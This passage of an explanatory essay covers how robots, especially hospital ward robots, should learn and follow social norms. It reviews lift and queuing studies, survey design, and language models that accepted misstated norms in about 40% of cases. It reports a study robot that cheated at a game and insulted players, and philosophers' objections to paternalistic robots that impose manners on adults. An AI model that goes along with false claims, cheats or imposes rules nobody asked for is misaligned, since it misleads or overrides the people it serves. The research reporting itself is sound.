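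Some of the answers marked wrong may be correct. The benchmark lists the rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice as Chinese, but Japan has the same rule. If Japan was among the other options, a model that chose it would lose a point.

A model can classify a norm correctly and still respond badly to a false claim about it. Six models classified at least 97% of the norms correctly. But when Liang and colleagues showed them plausible statements that misstated how widely a norm applies, they accepted the error or gave other incorrect guidance in 40% to 42% of cases. Llama models classified almost every universal norm correctly, yet responded incorrectly to more than 70% of statements that presented such a norm as a local custom. Another model, GPT-5.5, wrote all the statements and judged the responses, although two judges from other companies produced nearly the same ranking. Several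 of the tested models now have newer versions.

The test is about countries, so it doesn't show whether a model can distinguish nurses from visitors, but similar errors could happen on a ward. A robot might tell a nurse to end an urgent call because visitors aren't allowed to make calls. It might also treat patients' privacy as a rule for staff only and read out a patient's name in front of visitors. A designer should label each norm with the people it applies to and test what the robot does when one of those people enters.

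### The case for averaging

Averaging suits matters of degree, such as volume, speed and distance. Suppose half the people on a ward want the robot to speak at 65 decibels, because they are hard of hearing, and the other half want 55. At 60 decibels, everyone is 5 decibels from their preference. If annoyance equals the square of that difference, each person's annoyance is 25. At either 55 or 65, half the people have an annoyance of 0 and the other half 100, for an average of 50. When annoyance is measured this way, the average preference always produces the least annoyance overall, even though it may be nobody's first choice.

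A robot either takes a phone call or doesn't, so it has no middle option. Taking half of all calls would match the survey's 50% exactly, but it would annoy the visitors half the time and leave staff unsure whether the robot would answer.

An average is also more reliable than an estimate for one person. Even at a correlation of 0.57, Ozbey and colleagues' program accounted for only about a third of the variation in people's ratings (0.57² = 0.32), so a designer who acts on every apparent difference between individuals will often be responding to noise.

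A robot that treats everyone alike is also easier to predict and may seem fairer. Lee and colleagues found that the snack robot led employees to compare themselves with one another. If a robot openly interrupted one nurse but waited for another, the first nurse would probably want to know why.

These are good reasons to start with the average, as long as the designer has already checked for a split between groups. If 90% of one group accepts what 90% of another rejects, reporting only the average leaves out the survey's most useful result.

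### Who bears the cost?

If people really disagree about a yes-or-no matter, every rule the robot could follow costs somebody something.

| What the robot follows | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|
| The majority | The smaller group, whenever the two groups differ |
| The strictest rule | People who need the forbidden action |
| A different norm for each role | People whose role the robot gets wrong |
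| The wishes of whoever is present | Newcomers, and people who don't want the robot to recognise them |
| The owner's rule | People with no say in it, often patients and visitors |
| The answer it gets by asking | The people it interrupts |

If a robot follows the majority, the result depends on whom the designer counts. In the waiting room, surveying a few more staff than visitors would decide the disagreement in the staff's favor. The same people can also lose every time. In a ward with 30 staff and 10 patients, the staff could outvote the patients on noise, light and visiting hours, even though the patients are trying to sleep there.

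Following the strictest rule protects people who object, so it makes sense where a mistake could do serious harm. But if the robot obeys every objection, it will get little done. In a room of 20 people who each have an independent 10% chance of objecting to an action, there is an 88% chance that at least one will object. Sometimes there is no strictest rule, for example when one patient expects a greeting and her neighbour expects silence.

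A robot can follow different norms for people in different roles, which keeps most of the useful information without requiring a profile of each person. The designer has to survey each group, and the robot has to recognise roles, perhaps from uniforms or badges. It will sometimes mistake a doctor in ordinary clothes for a visitor. Separate norms also don't help when a single action affects people in different roles at once, as a call on the robot's loudspeaker would.

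Adapting to whoever is present works best when only one person is there, such as a patient in a single room. The robot has to store her preferences, which are personal data. In a shared room, it could use the preferences it has stored to look for an action that nobody there minds much.

The hospital's own rule is clear, and people know whom to complain to about it. Hospital rules on hygiene, privacy and safety should usually override the survey because they protect people who may not be in the room. On courtesy, the hospital has less reason to overrule the people who spend their days there.

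Asking people is the most direct solution, but it takes time from those who are busiest. People on the medical wards in Mutlu and Forlizzi's study would probably have tolerated the questions least. A visitor may also find it hard to say no when a nurse is listening. The robot should therefore ask rarely, do so in private if it can, and remember the answer.

The robot can often choose an action that both groups accept. If staff want it to take calls in the waiting room and visitors want quiet, it can take the calls in the corridor or receive them as text. The survey should include such alternatives, because if it covers only calls in the waiting room, researchers won't learn that both groups accept the corridor.

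When no alternative exists, a robot could reasonably follow the hospital's rule on safety and privacy first, then any norm for the role of the person concerned. If neither applies, it could follow the preference of the group that the action affects most. It should also record whose objections it overrides. If the log shows after a month that visitors lost nine out of ten disagreements, the hospital can decide whether that is acceptable.

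## Do people expect robots to follow the same norms as humans?

In the norm generation task, people are told that they are, for example, a farm worker, and then asked what they are supposed to do. A designer who uses their answers to guide a robot assumes that people want the same behaviour from a machine. Some answers don't transfer, since a robot without legs cannot take a seat. The assumption matters more for norms that a robot could follow, such as waiting its turn for a lift or keeping its distance from strangers.

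Tests of robots often assume that people expect robots to follow the same norms as humans. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, scored artificial agents on norms that people expect of one another, such as walking up to somebody before talking to them. According to *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023), researchers still need to find out whether this assumption is true.

*Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) describes an experiment in which De Graaf and Malle told two groups of people about the same behaviours, with a human performing them in one version and a robot in the other. Participants judged how desirable, intentional and surprising each behaviour was. In one example, a robot nurse brought an ill boy a big present. Participants judged some behaviours the same way for humans and robots and others differently,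 so a designer can't assume either that human norms apply to robots or that they don't.

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke showed 90 people pictures and descriptions of eight behaviours by a person or a humanoid robot. Participants saw much the same intentions behind the robot's behaviour as behind the person's. This makes it more plausible that people would hold a robot to norms at all, since they don't blame objects they see as having no intentions, such as a trolley standing in a corridor. But people who agree that a robot did something on purpose can still disagree about whether it should have done it.

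### Sharing a lift

In *Exploring machine-like behaviors for socially acceptable robot navigation in elevators*, Gallo, Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues (2022) studied lifts, an everyday setting with many unspoken norms. They watched how people use lifts, acted out the situation themselves with a robot in mind, and then tested their ideas in an online study. Participants distinguished between robots and humans on how close they may stand and who goes first, and preferred machine-like to human-like behaviour from robots.

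A person waiting for a lift chooses where to stand based on where others are standing. A machine-like robot could instead always wait in the same place, where people can see it and know what to expect. However, the online study was preliminary, and the participants only imagined sharing a lift.

The team therefore ran an in-person experiment in which a hidden operator controlled the robot (Gallo, Bioche and colleagues, 2023, *Investigating the Integration of Human-Like and Machine-Like Robot Behaviors*). According to *Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, an overview by Naver Labs Europe, the company that did the research, participants liked the fixed waiting places but still wanted the robot to adapt when the situation changed. They also wanted it to make its intention clear, especially when it was going to board first.

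### Do people let robots come closer?

In *Making Appearances*, Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021) compared how people reacted to a person and a robot who came too close. They asked 85 people, mostly recruited at the University of Amsterdam, to find five characters on a *Where's Waldo?* poster. The researchers had removed two of the characters so that nobody would finish early. After a minute, either a stranger or a robot about 140 cm tall approached from the participant's right and tried to get within 45 cm.

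Two coders scored the videos for negative emotional reactions, positive emotional reactions and physical avoidance, each out of 5. The three scores added up to an average of 11.26 for the person and 9.71 for the robot, a difference of almost one standard deviation. Joosse and colleagues suggest that people may be more lenient towards a robot because they don't think it knows any better, much as parents forgive a young child's bad manners.

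But the total includes pleasant facial expressions and leaning towards the intruder. People showed more of both kinds of emotion towards the person, and they stepped away from the person and the robot about equally. They may simply have found a person more interesting. The experimenter had also asked them beforehand to ignore the "other participant" or, when the intruder was the robot, the "materials", so the robot may have seemed like a piece of equipment.

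Noise could be another reason, because participants could hear the robot's motors, while the people approached quietly in flat shoes. In a second experiment by the same team, the sound a robot made improved people's impression of its approach. If the noise explains the result, a quieter robot would lose the advantage.

The experiment was also too small. Joosse and colleagues calculate that it needed 136 participants, and they now think the conclusion they drew from an earlier analysis of the same data was premature. Their result is a reason to ask people how close a robot may come, but it doesn't justify programming a ward robot to stand closer than a porter would.

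### Who goes first?

People seem to be stricter with robots than with humans about who goes first. Among people, whoever reaches a lift first usually boards first. *The Human Behind the Robot* (Babel, Hock and colleagues, 2024) reviews research in which most people expected service robots to be submissive. People were also less willing to comply when a robot asked for priority than when a human did.

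How the robot asks also matters. In an online study of 335 people by Babel et al. (2024), a delivery robot either appealed to participants or commanded them to let it into a lift first. *Hey, Robot! Don't Cut in Line* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises this and related work as showing that people dislike robots that command or threaten, and react well to robots that yield or apologise.

Many engineers treat giving way as a robot's duty. The tests in *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) require a robot to wait outside a narrow doorway if a person gets there first. Where their paths cross, it must stop completely and move on only when the person is out of sight. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) has a hospital robot back out of any corridor that is too narrow for two. But when the other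 party kept walking, as somebody looking at a phone might, the robot slowed down, tried to reverse, then stopped trying and was hit.

Kim and colleagues tested queuing for a lift with a real delivery robot and 30 participants in South Korea. The lift could carry only the participant or the robot at one time. Participants rated three situations from 1 to 7, with 7 being the best.

| Who arrived first, and who boarded first | How quick boarding felt | How sociable the robot seemed | Acceptance of the robot |
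|---|---|---|---|
| Person arrived first, robot boarded first | 3.07 | 3.46 | 4.10 |
| Robot arrived first, person boarded first | 4.94 | 4.84 | 5.20 |
| Person arrived first, person boarded first | 5.51 | 5.00 | 5.31 |

The ban on pushing in therefore seems to apply to robots too. The ratings in the last two rows did not differ significantly, and Kim and colleagues conclude that bystanders want a robot to respect the queue but don't need it to yield. But the participant boarded first in both situations. The experiment didn't test a robot that arrives first and keeps its turn, which is the one case where the two rules conflict. It also didn't test a human in the robot's place, so it can't show whether people object more to a robot pushing in than to a person doing so.

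The same participants also played customers who followed the robot's delivery in an app. As customers, they did not rate the robot significantly worse for pushing in than for waiting. Surveying only the people who receive a robot's deliveries could therefore miss objections from people at the lift.

Although people say that robots should give way, they often give way themselves. Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2016), in *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, found that walkers tended to let a robot cross first even when they were likely to have reached the crossing point before it, unlike when they met another person. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes pedestrians stepping aside for delivery robots that keep going, and calls this "robot privilege". One robot honked repeatedly at a person handing out leaflets who was absorbed in a phone, but went silently around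 a barking dog.

Caution could explain much of this, because a pedestrian can't be sure that a robot will stop. Whatever the reason, a robot that learned who goes first by watching people would probably learn that robots do. Asking people about priority could therefore give the opposite answer to watching them, and a robot that acted on what it saw would offend the people it learned from.

In an experiment with 86 participants, Babel and colleagues found that people gave a robot more priority when they could see that it represented a human. This is obvious with a telepresence robot that shows its user's face on a screen, but not with a closed delivery robot carrying somebody's pain medication. Babel and colleagues argue that people who push past a robot like that may be making a patient wait without realising it.

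### Norms that only robots have

A person can get into a lift without announcing it, but Adachi and Kakio (2025) consider it increasingly important to tell passengers when a robot is using the lift. A free list of norms for human visitors would not include this one, because human visitors don't need it.

Perhaps a robot should also make clear that it is a machine with fairly limited abilities. Gallo, Shreepriya and colleagues (2021), in *Considerations about social norms compliance in a shared elevator scenario*, warn that a robot with fully human-like manners can create an illusion of social competence. If a robot says "After you" in a pleasant voice, somebody may well ask it for directions and get no answer. The company's robots therefore signal with movement, lights and sounds instead of speech. A robot yields by rolling slowly backwards with pulsing blue lights, and claims priority by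 moving slowly forwards with an alert sound and a directional light.

Most participants understood both signals. They found the backward movement polite and the forward movement efficient but aggressive, so they thought only an urgent task justified moving forward. Some also misread movements that weren't meant as signals, such as when a robot paused for safety reasons and they thought it had decided to let them go first. A person who hesitates at a lift door causes the same confusion but can clear it up with a word or a glance. Robots therefore need a norm against movements that could be mistaken for signals, or at least a quick way to correct a false impression.

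Many robots, unlike human porters, need a camera to avoid bumping into people on a ward. "Do not film patients" is a good norm for visitors, but a robot like this couldn't see where it was going if it had to follow it. The ward would have to decide whether the robot may use images to steer, whether it may store them, and who may see them. A survey can't settle these questions by itself, because hospitals also have to follow privacy law, but it can show where people would be upset by recording that the law allows.

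### When a robot is rude

In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues had 80 people play 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a robot. The robot cheated, cursed or insulted the player, while in a control group it just stretched its hand. All three breaches provoked strong emotional reactions, but only cheating made people talk to the robot more and made them more likely to describe it afterwards as an agent, something that acts of its own accord.

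*Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) appears to summarise the same experiment, although it describes the game as a card game. It reports that cheating and insults left people with lasting bad feelings, whereas the cursing amused them. It also cites earlier work in which robots got away with crass humour better than humans did.

One possible reason for the difference is that cheating and insults harm somebody, while a curse need not be aimed at anyone. If so, people might forgive a robot that curses when it drops a tray, but they wouldn't forgive one that takes a visitor's place at the lift. Yasuda's experiment can't show whether people are more lenient with robots, because nobody played against a human who cheated or swore. A cursing robot would also probably amuse fewer people in a hospital, where the stakes are higher than in a laboratory game.

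### Should robots follow norms at all?

Two philosophers argue that even if a survey established exactly which norms people want a robot to follow, the robot could still do harm by following them. Their reason is that people follow many norms out of habit or social pressure, not because the norms are good.

One of their worries is whose norms the robot learns. In many western European workplaces, people expect visitors to uncover their faces. A receptionist robot that politely asked everyone to do so would offend a woman who covers her face for religious reasons. Asking more people wouldn't necessarily help, because a majority can outvote everyone else, and majorities have supported terrible norms, including racial segregation in the United States.

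The philosophers also object to robots that make people behave. If a company builds a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word, the company imposes its own manners on adults who are harming nobody. The philosophers call this paternalism, and consider it more serious when a robot stands in for a nurse or doctor and tells patients to lose weight without consulting them first.

A robot can uphold norms that its users would like to be rid of. When people overestimate the support for a norm, which is called pluralistic ignorance, a robot that follows the norm looks like one more supporter. Habit can also uphold unwanted norms, even when people judge the support for them correctly. For example, staff who believe in equality might still choose a masculine voice for a robot that gives instructions and a feminine voice for one that helps, which would strengthen the idea that men make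 better leaders.

Norms can also change faster than a robot adapts. Many Europeans stopped shaking hands within weeks when COVID-19 spread. A robot that keeps revising its norms could keep a norm too long or drop it too soon, because the first people to abandon a norm look just like people who are breaking it.

The last worry is that robots change norms. A robot with a nurse's manner still can't give medicine or handle an emergency, so patients have to remember not to ask it for more painkillers, and nurses not to leave it alone with a patient for too long. Nobody chose these new norms, and both groups might prefer the old ones. Pedestrians now step aside for delivery robots, which suggests that this worry is realistic.

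### What defenders of norm learning can reply

The philosophers think researchers should continue, but recommend involving users, including people from marginalised groups, and updating the robot's norms over time. Defenders of norm learning can accept this advice and still answer several of the objections.

The best answer to the charge of paternalism is that a robot can follow a norm without enforcing it. A delivery robot can lower its volume in a library without telling the readers to be quiet. If designers restrict the robot to norms for its own conduct, it won't ask anybody to uncover their face, and it won't refuse to serve people who swear. This restriction doesn't solve every problem, since the robot's voice is part of its own conduct.

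A robot can know a norm without obeying it. A hospital that wants its robot to depart from a custom has to know that the custom exists and whom the departure will surprise. Leaving norms out would not make the robot neutral, because it would still have some voice, keep some distance from people and board the lift before or after them. Its designers would decide these things out of habit, without discussing them.

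A written list has an advantage over the habits of a human workforce, because a committee can read it and remove an unjust norm before the robot acts on it. The survey can ask people for their private views as well as what they think their colleagues believe, which would reveal many unwanted norms. The philosophers suggest group discussions to find out which norms people really endorse. But somebody who hides an opinion from colleagues may well hide it in a discussion with them, so it would be better to start with an anonymous questionnaire.

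Two of the objections remain strong. First, a survey can show what a community demands but not whether the demand is just, so somebody has to be responsible for overruling it when it isn't. Second, a survey done before a robot arrives in a hospital can't show how the robot will change the ward. The hospital would have to ask again later and be prepared to withdraw the robot if the answers are bad.

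### How to word a survey for a robot

The first change is to name the robot as the one who acts. "Are you supposed to let others board first?" is about a person. For a robot, the question could be: "A waist-high delivery robot is taking pain medication to a patient, and it reached the lift before you. Should it board first or let you go ahead?" This wording also covers the case Kim and colleagues left out.

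Respondents need to know enough about the robot to answer. The description should include its size, speed and noise, whether it records, who it is working for, and what happens if it is late. A short video would be better, since many people have never met such a robot. In *Robots Waiting for the Elevator* (Racca, Willamowski and colleagues, 2025), experts marked where a robot could acceptably wait in 125 computer-generated scenes. They marked every scene both for a robot that intends to yield and for one that has priority, because the two may need to wait in different places. A ward survey could likewise ask about both a routine delivery and an urgent one.

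To find out which human norms people also apply to robots, the designer can ask half the respondents the same question about a human porter. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) made a similar comparison in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, using decisions that either a human or a language model made on somebody's behalf in two economic games. People considered some decisions less appropriate when the language model made them, although the most common rating stayed the same. A ward survey could easily miss a shift that small. If 30 people rate each version on a scale from 0 to 9, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the margin of error for the difference is about one point. It therefore makes sense to compare the two versions only for norms that are likely to differ, such as those about distance and priority, and to ask about the robot alone for the rest.

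Each person should see only one version, with either a human or a robot. Somebody who rates a porter and then a robot doing the same thing will guess that the researcher is looking for a difference, and may rate them differently as a result.

Free lists need a different question too, because people leave out whatever a human colleague wouldn't need to be told. *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* (2024) points out that even experts don't state all the expectations of their own field. Asking nurses "What would you have to tell this robot that you wouldn't have to tell a new colleague?" should remind them of some of the missing norms. Walking the robot's route with a nurse and repeating the question at every door, lift and bedside would help even more.

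The survey should ask separately what people owe the robot, for example whether a visitor should step aside for it in a corridor. Otherwise a respondent who steps aside to be safe may report that the robot has the right of way. Since people's first answers are partly guesses about a machine they don't know, the hospital should ask them the same questions again after they have worked beside it for a few weeks.
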